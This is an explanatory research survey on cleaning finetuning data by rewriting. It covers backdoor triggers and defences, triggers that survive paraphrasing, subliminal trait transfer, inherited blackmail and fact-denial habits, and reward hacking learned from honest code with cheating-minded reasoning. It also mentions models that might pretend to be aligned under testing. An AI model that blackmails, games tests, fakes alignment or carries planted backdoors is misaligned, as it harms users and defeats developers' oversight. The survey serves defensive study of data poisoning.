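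They compared open-book rewriting with three rewriters that saw no examples. One had nearly the same safety instruction as open-book rewriting, one had only the words "Paraphrase the following text", and one, called dynamic prompt rewriting, had a longer instruction about security and relevance. They also tested four defences that don't change the data. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the finetuned model generates text, and CROW changes the training process to make the model's layers behave more consistently. Of the other two, one stores the model's weights at lower precision and one searches for a safer setting of the randomness in its output.

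The table gives the average attack success rate over all backdoors and models. The last column is calculated from these averages.

| Defence | Attack success | Reduction from no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | – |
| Rewriting with safe examples | 30.7% | 58.8% |
| Rewriting with a safety instruction | 40.2% | 46.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 45.0% |
| Dynamic prompt rewriting | 42.9% | 42.5% |
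| CleanGen | 49.0% | 34.3% |
| Adjusted randomness | 67.1% | 10.1% |
| CROW | 68.6% | 8.0% |
| Lower precision | 71.5% | 4.2% |

Rewriting with safe examples lowered attack success by 23.6% relative to the safety instruction alone, 25.1% relative to plain paraphrase and 37.3% relative to CleanGen. The paper's headline figure of 51% is the average across all four defences that do not rewrite. Three of those barely worked, so the comparison with CleanGen is more informative.

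The results also varied by model. With safe examples, attack success was 16.5% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, slightly worse than CleanGen's 14.7%. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 44.6%, only 2.4 points lower than with plain paraphrase.

Rewriting took little time. In a test of one backdoor on that Llama model, the whole process took 4.68 minutes without a defence and 6.48 minutes with safe examples, an increase of 38%, and the rewriting itself took just over a minute. CleanGen took 33.67 minutes, nearly all of it spent generating the test answers. A developer only has to rewrite the data once, but CleanGen slows the model every time someone uses it.

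Halloran and Bhatt tested whether rewriting harms ordinary data by applying it to LIMA, a clean instruction dataset, and finetuning the four models on the result. With safe examples, the average score on seven standard tests stayed level with finetuning on the original LIMA for one model and rose by up to 1.5 points for the others. However, six of the seven tests are multiple-choice, and Epifano's multiple-choice medical exams did not detect even training on thousands of bad answers. The LIMA scores also don't show whether a model still learns the style or detail of the original responses.

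### How much of the backdoor remains

After the best rewriting, 30.7% of attacks still succeeded. Some of these may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, a close relative of one of the models here, answered about a third of the harmful test requests before any poisoning. Halloran and Bhatt don't report this baseline for their own models, so the remaining successes could be mostly due to the backdoor or mostly requests the models would have answered without it.

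They also report success rates only for prompts with the trigger. The harmful answers and the refusals in the dataset appear to concern the same 400 requests. If a rewriter removed the triggers and changed nothing else, each request would appear once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. A model that fitted this data exactly would comply about half the time, with or without the trigger. The rate for plain paraphrase, 41.0%, is not far from half, so paraphrasing may have partly turned the backdoor into general compliance. Testing the same models without the trigger would have shown whether it did.

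The measure could also err in the opposite direction, by overstating how well the defence works. It counts every refusal as a success, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. The tests on LIMA would not reveal this problem, because they used different finetuned models.

### Breaking triggers and removing harmful content

Plain paraphrase did nearly as well as the safety instruction, even though its prompt did not mention safety. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from disrupting the trigger. "BadMagic" adds nothing to the meaning of a question about cars, so a paraphraser may drop or change it. If it does, the student is no longer trained on the exact trigger. This is an inference, since Halloran and Bhatt did not count how many triggers survived.

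Their experiment on poison without a trigger supports this. They mixed 100 harmful requests with compliant answers into 4,900 harmless rows, finetuned the same four models, and measured how often each complied with the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test. The averages below are calculated from the four models' results.

| Training data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| No finetuning | 13.1% |
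| Poisoned data, not rewritten | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 61.9% |
| Rewriting with a safety instruction | 59.8% |
| Dynamic prompt rewriting | 44.4% |
| Rewriting with safe examples | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrase reduced harmful compliance by only a tenth when there was no trigger to break, compared with a reduction of almost half in successful attacks in the backdoor tests. The safety instruction did barely better, so it apparently left much of the harmful content in place. The two experiments also differ in their share of poisoned rows and in how they graded answers, which may explain some of the difference.

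The safe examples made a much bigger difference here, cutting compliance by about 48% compared with the safety instruction alone. They probably helped the rewriter change what the text asked for or recommended, not just its wording. Even so, the models complied more than twice as often as before the poisoning.

### Triggers that survive a paraphrase

The triggers in the backdoor tests are easy for a rewriter to remove because they are unrelated to the requests around them. But an attacker who expects rewriting can choose a trigger that a faithful paraphrase has to keep.

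Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned benchmark, knowing that some developers train on paraphrased benchmark questions to raise their scores. The researchers planted four kinds of trigger in multiple-choice questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase the questions.

| Trigger | Paraphrased questions that kept it |
|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 0% |
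| Invisible characters | 0–0.8% |
| AI as the subject of the question | 99.6–100% |
| Parentheses around the answer letters | 100% |

With 5% of the questions poisoned, a model finetuned on the paraphrases chose the attacker's answer on over 99% of new questions containing either of the triggers that survived paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues ran each setup once, but chance is unlikely to explain so large an effect. However, the paraphrasing was not meant to remove poison. Since the planted answers were wrong, a rewriter that solved each question itself could correct them without detecting the trigger, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

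Rewording a trigger may not disable it either. *Semantic Containment* trained a model to misbehave after the phrase "it looks like a duck".

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with the exact trigger phrase and 23.8% of the time with the variant "it quacks like a duck". A model can evidently learn a trigger by its meaning, so if a rewriter replaced "Current year: 2024" with "It is now 2024" in every poisoned row, the student might still respond to the attacker's original phrase.

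False claims also tend to survive rewriting, as one did in the forum posts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examined poison that an attacker could post in website comments for developers to collect as pretraining data. Rewriting removed the signal from unnatural strings, such as those meant to make a model produce nonsense, but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims, which favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus.

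Some poisoned examples contain neither a visible trigger nor a visibly bad response. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used such examples to plant hidden preferences that survived a paraphrase of every response.

A rewriter that removes most of the poison may still leave enough for a working backdoor. For three of the backdoors that Li and colleagues tested, attack success was between 88% and 95% with 400 poisoned rows, and still between 81% and 86% with 100. If those results carry over, a rewriter that neutralised three-quarters of the poisoned rows would barely weaken the attack. Partial cleaning could even tie the bad behaviour more closely to the trigger, if the rewriter fixed bad responses only in rows without it. Developers who rewrite suspect data therefore need to know how many poisoned rows come through unchanged. They can estimate this by planting harmless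 test triggers before rewriting and counting how many remain.

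## Traits passed on by the models that write and rewrite the data

The rewriter writes nearly every word of the new responses, so a student model finetuned on them may learn the rewriter's traits along with the intended skill. Readers and judge models can see some of these traits in the data, such as the refusals that Becker and colleagues' student model learned to overuse, but they can find no sign of others in the text.

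### Owls, numbers and a shared base model

The first evidence for invisible traits came from an experiment in *Subliminal Learning* by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it generate number sequences, and discarded every sequence that broke a strict format. They then finetuned the original model, without the instruction, on the rest. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to a Nature Asia press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite.

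Code and written-out maths reasoning also carried traits. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and through maths reasoning that they had filtered for correct answers and acceptable content. The researchers tried to find the traits in the data with prompted classifiers, by showing a model examples, and by reading many samples themselves, but none of these methods worked reliably.

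The transfer depended on teacher and student starting from the same base model. Numbers written by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Any capable student should have been able to pick up a hidden meaning about owls in the numbers, so the signal seems to consist of patterns that affect only models with nearly the same weights.

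Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. A simplified case shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change $\Delta_T$. On an input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta_S = \eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\, \Delta_T$, and so

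$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \|J(x)\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student can't move away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is about. But the result doesn't establish how far the student moves, or whether its behaviour changes noticeably after thousands of steps.

The effect varies by trait and model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, successfully repeated the animal experiment and then tested politicians. A Qwen student finetuned on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an unbiased teacher. But numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made the same model less likely to name those animals. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait, for reasons that remain unknown.

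### Faithful paraphrases from a biased rewriter

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to a rewriting pipeline than finetuning on random numbers, which few developers do. GPT-4.1 nano was both the rewriter and the student. A system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) told the rewriter to love a particular animal. The rewriter then paraphrased 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes and brick walls, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning and leave out its own views.

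GPT-4o mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those scoring 0.95 or below. They also removed any paraphrase containing a word linked to the animal, such as "ocean", "dive" or "fin" for dolphins. A second judge, GPT-5 mini, checked a sample of the accepted paraphrases in the conditions with the strongest effects and rejected only about 2%. Most of those had ordinary faults such as bad grammar or a chatty opening.

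The student trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases and then answered 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. A control student trained on paraphrases by the same model without the system prompt. Any quirk of the sentences, the judges or the finetuning would affect both students equally, so the table gives the difference between them in percentage points.

| Rewriter's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences disparaging the animal |
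|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the rewriter paraphrased insults to its favourite animal, such as the claim that dolphins are bullies. The student came to prefer dolphins almost as much as in the first experiment. Frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain this, because the control student was finetuned on paraphrases of the same insults. It named dolphins 34.4% of the time, which is not clearly different from the 31.8% before finetuning.

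The rewriter occasionally softened an insult, for example by turning "brutal predators" into "fierce hunters". In the sample that the second judge checked, Gisler and colleagues found seven such cases for dolphins (0.3% of the accepted paraphrases) and two for eagles (0.1%). That seems far too few to produce an effect of this size.

A more worrying possibility is that the biased rewriter used a slightly warmer tone throughout. Gisler and colleagues compared word counts and found no obvious clue, though a few words in their lists are suggestive. "Enjoy" appears eight times in the dolphin-lover's paraphrases and once in the control's, and "harmony" appears six times and once. In a comparison across a whole vocabulary, some words will differ this much by chance, and a handful of words in 10,000 sentences gives a student very little to learn from. Finetuning a student from a different model family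 on the same paraphrases would have helped settle this, because that student could learn a warmer tone but probably not a signal specific to GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers did not run that test or have people check the paraphrases.

They also tested only preferences for favourite animals. A separate experiment used a broadly misaligned rewriter, with Llama-3.1-8B as both rewriter and student. The rewriter paraphrased a public instruction dataset, and a judge removed paraphrases that scored below 78 out of 100 for alignment. The student's rate of misaligned answers still rose from 0.3% to 5.5%. This is weaker evidence of a hidden signal, because the remaining text averaged only about 80, and some of it may have contained mildly bad advice that the student learned from directly.

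The dolphin-loving model was an excellent rewriter by Jiang and colleagues' definition. All its paraphrases of the unrelated sentences would have passed a check for mentions of dolphins, and they stayed close to the originals. But both of these conditions apply only to the text, and meeting them did not prevent the student from changing.

### A direction in the model's activations

The theorem covers a teacher whose weights have changed. The dolphin-loving teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its prompt, so the theorem doesn't explain its influence on the student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns this vector. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour,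 for instance toward talking like a pirate.

To test this, they measured two average shifts. Let $h(s, x)$ be a model's activations when it reads the system prompt $s$ followed by a training prompt $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

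As a model was finetuned on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, the effect of the finetuning came to point in a similar direction to the effect of telling the original model to love cats. Finetuning on an unbiased teacher's numbers produced almost no alignment with the effect of that instruction.

When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher was still instructed to love cats. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model gave it much of the preference without any finetuning. Undoing the student's shift along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of its learned behaviour.

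This account explains how training on numbers can give a model a love of cats. Adding the cat vector makes the model talk about cats, but it also has side effects that depend on that model's weights, such as a slight preference for certain digits. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the pattern in the digits. The easiest way for the student to match that pattern is to adopt the vector, which makes it talk about cats too. In a different model, the same vector would have different side effects, or none, so training on the digits would not make it talk about cats.

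The account also implies that a student shouldn't acquire a trait if adding the trait's vector directly to the original model doesn't change its answers. This held up in Qwen2.5-7B, where the effects of adding the vector and of finetuning were clearly correlated across 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither had any effect.

Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with paraphrases. They told Llama-3.1-8B to love tigers, had it paraphrase Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and finetuned the same model on the filtered paraphrases. The finetuned model acquired the preference, and a single direction again accounted for most of the effect. This makes it less likely that Gisler and colleagues' result is specific to GPT-4.1 nano.

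However, Blank and colleagues saw the transfer only with LoRA. It failed in all three models they tried with full finetuning, which adjusts all the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, and also found that the effect is weak when the LoRA matrices are very small or very large. The effect also depends heavily on the prompt. In one setting, a Qwen student finetuned with its default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, and in only 12.9% without it.

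Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on traits. That is probably true for an attacker, but a developer who finetunes with LoRA and keeps the same system prompt throughout, as is common, meets the conditions for it without intending to. The paraphrasing experiment with dolphins used OpenAI's finetuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the method that service uses.

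### Traits that cross between model families

Students also inherit traits from teachers that don't share their base model. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, studied three habits of Gemini 3 Flash that appear after supervised finetuning: it expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a contrived test.

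To find where the student model's traits came from, researchers finetuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from the dataset used for OLMo 3, with answers from different teacher models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student still doubted the date and still blackmailed. When other companies' models wrote them, both habits mostly disappeared, so these habits came largely from the teacher's answers. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed, whichever model answered them.

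The researchers then looked for the Gemini answers that made the student model doubt the date and resort to blackmail. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date, and about 5% had one that involved role-play. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to the date prompts with the original OLMo answers, and kept the rest, the student stopped doubting the date. The same swap on the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Dropping those prompts altogether, instead of replacing their answers, had almost no effect on either habit.

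This is the clearest case so far of replacement succeeding where deletion fails, and it resembles the result with bad medical advice. Deleting the prompts leaves the student with no examples of how to treat dates, while Gemini's other answers still suggest the kind of assistant that would doubt dates. Using a different teacher's answers gives the student examples of a different behaviour. Engels and Nanda could not determine whether the habit spreads because the student infers a whole character or because milder versions of the habit remain in the other answers.

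Engels and Nanda doubt that subliminal learning is responsible, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights. The students also doubted the date less often than their teachers did but blackmailed more often, so they weren't simply copying them. Engels and Nanda think that the student learns a tendency to role-play and that this leads to the blackmail. A developer could check every training answer for signs of blackmail and never think to look for role-play. Both researchers call the results preliminary, and they published the work as an informal update.

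A follow-up with open models reproduced the main pattern. The teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in nearly every run of the test, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which is from a different model family. The training set had 20,000 prompts, of which 844 involved role-play.

| Answers in the training data | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| No finetuning | 4.7% |
| Gemma on all prompts | 25.8% |
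| Gemma, with the role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma, with Qwen's answers on the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

The replacement answers came from a Qwen model that blackmails in only 2% of runs, so some of Gemma's influence remained. The transfer doesn't always happen, since training a smaller Qwen base model on Gemma's answers produced almost no blackmail.

In the same follow-up, a model picked up a trait from data that showed almost no sign of it. Qwen3.5-9B denies documented facts about topics that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. It answered the 20,000 general prompts, and a classifier found only four answers that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. After finetuning on the other answers, Llama-3.2-3B denied about 35% of the documented facts put to it, up from about 1%. Adding another model's honest answers to 660 questions about China lowered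 this to about 5%.

A developer who uses Qwen to clean up a dataset of cooking questions might therefore end up with a student model that is less truthful about Chinese history. This is an extrapolation, because Qwen wrote these answers from scratch, and a rewriter that stays close to an existing response has less opportunity to pass on its own traits.

### Whose identity the student takes on

Telling the rewriter to imitate the style of the original text may not keep the rewriter's own traits out of the data. An experiment from August 2026 suggests that imitation changes the style without removing the writer's influence. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 1,000 prompts while imitating one another, giving them either the name of the model to imitate or three anonymous examples of its answers. They then removed explicit mentions of identity from the answers,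 finetuned three open-weight student models on them, and asked the students which model they were.

When one model wrote answers imitating another, students finetuned on those answers claimed to belong to the writer's model family 17.7 percentage points more often than students finetuned on answers by people. They claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often than students finetuned on the same writer's ordinary answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

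A classifier trained to distinguish the three models' normal answers scored the imitations 13.7 points closer to their target and the students' later writing 10.6 points closer. So the students' writing became somewhat more like Claude's, while their answers identified them as GPT.

In one exception, when Gemini imitated Claude, the DeepSeek student's claims about itself shifted toward Claude. Most combinations had only one training run, and the comparison with human answers is imperfect because finetuning on those answers suppressed the students' earlier claims about themselves. What a model calls itself may also have little to do with how it behaves. Still, the experiment shows that a student can learn something from the model that rewrote its data even when a judge of style approves that model's imitation of another.

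### Whether rewriting removes a hidden signal

So far the rewriter has been the source of the trait, but a developer may instead have data from a suspect teacher and want a trustworthy rewriter to clean it. There are good reasons to think this can work. In 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal in number sequences to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), excluding these tokens from training mostly removed the transfer. Gisler and colleagues add that Schrodi's group found weaker transfer when the student's prompts were paraphrases of the teacher's.

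A thorough rewrite of the responses should damage such a signal more, because it replaces the tokens. If a rewriter from another model family rewords a sentence completely, the teacher's small preferences between words can survive only where the rewriter copies them. But generative data refinement aims for the smallest change that meets the criterion. A rewriter that replaces one phone number in a long message leaves all the other tokens in place, along with any signal they carry. The rewriting that best preserves the wanted content is therefore also the most likely to preserve a hidden trait.

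The direct evidence is mixed. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teachers with an animal preference write solutions to maths problems, then paraphrased the problems. The students still acquired the preference in many of the setups. However, the teachers' solutions were left unchanged, so the experiment did not test response rewriting.

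In earlier work on identity, radically changing the language and formatting of the teacher's answers eliminated nearly all the transfer in two of three students. The third, DeepSeek, kept a substantial part of it, perhaps because it learned from the substance of the answers as well as their style. By contrast, Draganov and colleagues found that a planted preference survived paraphrasing by another model. Gisler and colleagues point out, however, that the text in an early version of that work still contained associations with the preference.

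A developer can't tell from the rewritten text which of these outcomes has occurred. The safest assumption is that rewriting weakens a hidden signal by an unknown amount, which depends on how much of the wording changes.

### The student itself or another model

The obvious candidates for a rewriter are the student itself and some stronger model. Having the student rewrite its own training data is a kind of self-distillation, and its main attraction is that the new responses stay close to what the student would write anyway. The loss then has little to push on except the intended changes. For answers $y$ that a model samples from its own probabilities, the average push is exactly zero at the start of training:

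$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If a developer keeps only the good answers, the training updates no longer cancel out, and their sum moves the model towards whatever distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

The control runs of Yanagisawa and colleagues are consistent with this. Five small models wrote solutions to GSM8K problems under their normal prompts, and each was then trained on its own solutions that had the right final answer. Their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on average, probably partly because they learned to write out their reasoning, but their probability of naming the animals under study barely changed.

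Unlike a model that only answers the prompt, a rewriter sees instructions and an old response that the student won't see. Its output therefore doesn't follow the student's own probabilities, and training on it still shifts the student. In the paraphrasing experiments, the rewriter's bias came entirely from its system prompt, and the student absorbed it because the two shared a base model. A prompt that describes the rewriter as an extremely cautious safety officer, for example, might affect the student in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested ordinary rewriting prompts for this, so it is safer for developers who use the student as the rewriter to keep the prompt plain.

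A student that rewrites its own finetuning data also can't remove a trait that it already has and doesn't identify as a fault. It may edit the data poorly as well. In the tests on private data, smaller rewriters replaced far more harmless numbers than Gemini Pro 1.5 did.

Rewriting the data with a different model from the student avoids most, but not all, of the risk of subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes the effect as most consistent when the two derive from the same model, and as possible in some cases when they don't. In Epifano's experiment, the rewriter and student came from different families, and the rewriter's paraphrases of bad advice had no clear effect on misaligned answers. A different model still brings its ordinary traits to the data, including how it handles role-play, dates or Chinese politics.

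Using several rewriters would dilute the habits of each, but perhaps some habits less than others. When Engels and Nanda replaced a random share of the OLMo answers with Gemini's, doubts about the date rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share. Blackmail rose faster, so a small share of Gemini's answers was enough to pass on much of the habit. Adding more rewriters may therefore not stop one rewriter's serious fault from being passed on.

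For a narrow edit that the student can do well, such as translation, the student with a plain prompt is probably the safer rewriter. Corrections usually need a stronger model, because the student may not know the right answers. In that case it makes sense to choose a model that behaves well on the dataset's prompts and similar ones, since the successful swaps had this in common.

### Auditing the rewriter and tracing its influence

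Rewritten text may show no sign of an unwanted trait, so it is better to test the rewriter. Gisler and colleagues suggest evaluating the model that generates the data directly. The test should use the same system prompt as the rewriting, because testing GPT-4.1 nano under its normal prompt would not have revealed the dolphin-lover. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that only pretends to be aligned might behave well in such tests.

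The developer should also test the finetuned student for traits beyond the rewriter's known faults. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how a teacher's trait affects a set of traits in the student, and found that the student often becomes more likely to show a related trait, which a test for the original trait alone can miss. Measures of variety won't reveal these traits either, even though Jiang and colleagues' rewritten forum posts did well on them, because a biased model's paraphrases can be as varied as any others.

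A control student makes such tests much more sensitive. Gisler and colleagues could attribute the 19 points to the system prompt only because they had trained a second student on paraphrases written without it. A developer can do something similar by having two unrelated models rewrite the same sample of data and comparing students trained on each version.

Provenance is the record of where each response came from. For rewritten data, it would include the rewriter's name and version, its full prompt and the source of the original response. Keeping this record takes almost no effort, but reconstructing it later is hard. If a developer discovered a fault in one rewriter, they could use the record to find every row it rewrote. Goodfire's researchers could delete every pair that involved the four worst writers only because the dataset recorded who wrote each answer.

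These measures work best when the developer has some idea of what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, developed a method that doesn't require this. They assume that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, while the skills it teaches vary by task. So they have one teacher write $m$ datasets for different tasks, finetune the same base model separately on each, and look for a weight change that is nearly the same each time.

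Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in weights from dataset $j$, $\bar\Delta$ the average change, and $S$ the matrix describing how the changes vary around that average. The estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides each direction's average by its variance. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait direction, and by 9, 3 and 3 along a perpendicular direction for some skill. The average change is 1 along the trait direction and 5 along the skill direction, so it points mostly toward the skill. The variances are about 0.0067 and 8, so dividing by them gives 150 for the trait and 0.6 for the skill, and the estimate points almost entirely toward the trait.

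Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. For each task they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's change in weights. In the results they present, subtracting the direction at some strength removed the animal preference with little or no loss of performance on the task.

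To identify an unknown trait, they pushed the weights much further along the same line. The model then began to mention owls in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Its performance on the task collapsed, but this doesn't matter for a diagnosis. A person reading the answers could see that the trait involved owls without having suspected it beforehand.

The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so someone has to interpret the result. It would also pick up a wanted trait that appears in every dataset, such as a polite tone required by the rewriter's instructions. A trait that appears only in some contexts, like a backdoor, may violate the method's assumption that traits are consistent. Egan and colleagues tested animal preferences in one model with small LoRA matrices, and list conditional traits as future work.

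Applying this approach to a rewriter would mean running the rewriter on several quite different datasets and finetuning the student on each, which is more work than most developers put into a single dataset. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes an easier approach that looks for the trait in a single student's LoRA weights. It compares the weights with directions for individual words, which the researchers compute from the base model. This doesn't require the training data, so it could also help someone who has downloaded a finetuned model and doesn't know which models wrote its data.

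## Misbehaviour that no single response shows

A model finetuned on clean text can misbehave even when the text carries no hidden signal from the rewriter. The criterion $h$ evaluates one response at a time, but the student learns from all the responses together and may learn a trait that no single response shows.

### Unpopular tastes

Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on short answers to questions about taste in art, music, colours, architecture and atmosphere. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the examples, and every answer stated an unpopular preference, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos or admiring Soviet-era housing blocks. The finetuned model then gave misaligned answers to the eight standard open questions. Finetuning on popular tastes did not have this effect.

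*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) reports that models finetuned on unpopular tastes gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time, and that the rate for popular tastes was notably lower. Woodruff developed the dataset after noticing that models misaligned by other data, such as lies or medical disinformation, tended to like unpopular art and music. The effect persisted when the training answers were mild in tone or came with long explanations. It also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B, though Tan and colleagues found it weaker there than in GPT-4.1.

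*Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports a lower rate for a dataset of aesthetic preferences: 54 of 918 coherent answers, or 5.9%. However, it counted an answer as misaligned only if the judge's alignment score was below 30, whereas Tan and colleagues used 50. Almost a quarter of the 1,200 answers were incoherent, so the finetuning may also have damaged the model more generally. The paper warns that such results don't show whether the model's character changed, its safety training weakened, or it lost ability.

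Tan and colleagues suspect that the model perceives malign intent in the odd answers. A reader of Woodruff's post suggested instead that the model learned to give unpopular answers of every kind, some of which a judge rates as misaligned. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need test questions whose ethical answer is unpopular.

A rewriter told to remove harmful content would leave all of these answers unchanged, which would be correct by Jiang and colleagues' definition because every answer already meets it. Replacing the odd tastes with popular ones would probably prevent the misbehaviour, because the result would resemble the control dataset. But the developer would first have to suspect that the tastes were the problem, and one who wanted an assistant with eccentric taste would lose what the data was meant to teach.

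### Ninety harmless facts

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues used a dataset of 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as one that names Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format. After finetuning on this data, GPT-4.1 behaved normally on most prompts. When a prompt asked for the unusual format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to open questions were misaligned. The podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed one of the researchers, points out that the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

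Millions of people like Wagner, so one such answer identifies nobody, but the evidence from many answers multiplies. Let $c$ be the hypothesis that a particular character gave all the answers in a dataset $D$. If the answers are independent, then

$$\frac{P(c \mid D)}{P(\text{not } c \mid D)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(\text{not } c)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, c)}{p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{not } c)}$$

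Suppose each answer is only 1.2 times as likely to come from this character as from anyone else. Ninety answers then multiply the odds that the character wrote them by about 13 million. If a rewriter made half of them neutral, the other 45 would still multiply the odds by about 3,700. Finetuning does not literally carry out this calculation, but adopting the character makes many of the answers more probable at once, which lowers the loss.

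Whether a reply is appropriate can also depend on its context. A reply that quotes a patient's records to the patient's doctor would breach privacy if it were given to a stranger. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that finetuning on data that is aligned in its original context can lead a model to give unsafe, discriminatory or privacy-violating answers. It concludes that filtering samples one at a time for safety may not be enough.

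### Honest code with reasoning about cheating

A response can also have a good final answer but include reasoning that teaches something bad. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which counted as reward hacking. When the system prompt encouraged this, the model did it 28% of the time.

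The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and selected honest ones. They used a judge model to remove any remaining hacks, then removed two or three more by hand. This left 146 examples, all with honest code. They finetuned GPT-4o mini on these examples without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than it had before finetuning. But when they kept the system prompt in the training data, finetuning on the honest answers reduced hacking.

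The likely cause is the reasoning that precedes the code. The model mentions the test cases in half of the reasoning texts, states an intention to pass them in 32%, and identifies one as incorrect in 20%. In one example, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, and the expected answer in one test is wrong. The model points out the error, considers adding a condition to pass the test, and then writes the correct program. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training on such examples taught the model to think about hacking more often, which led it to hack.

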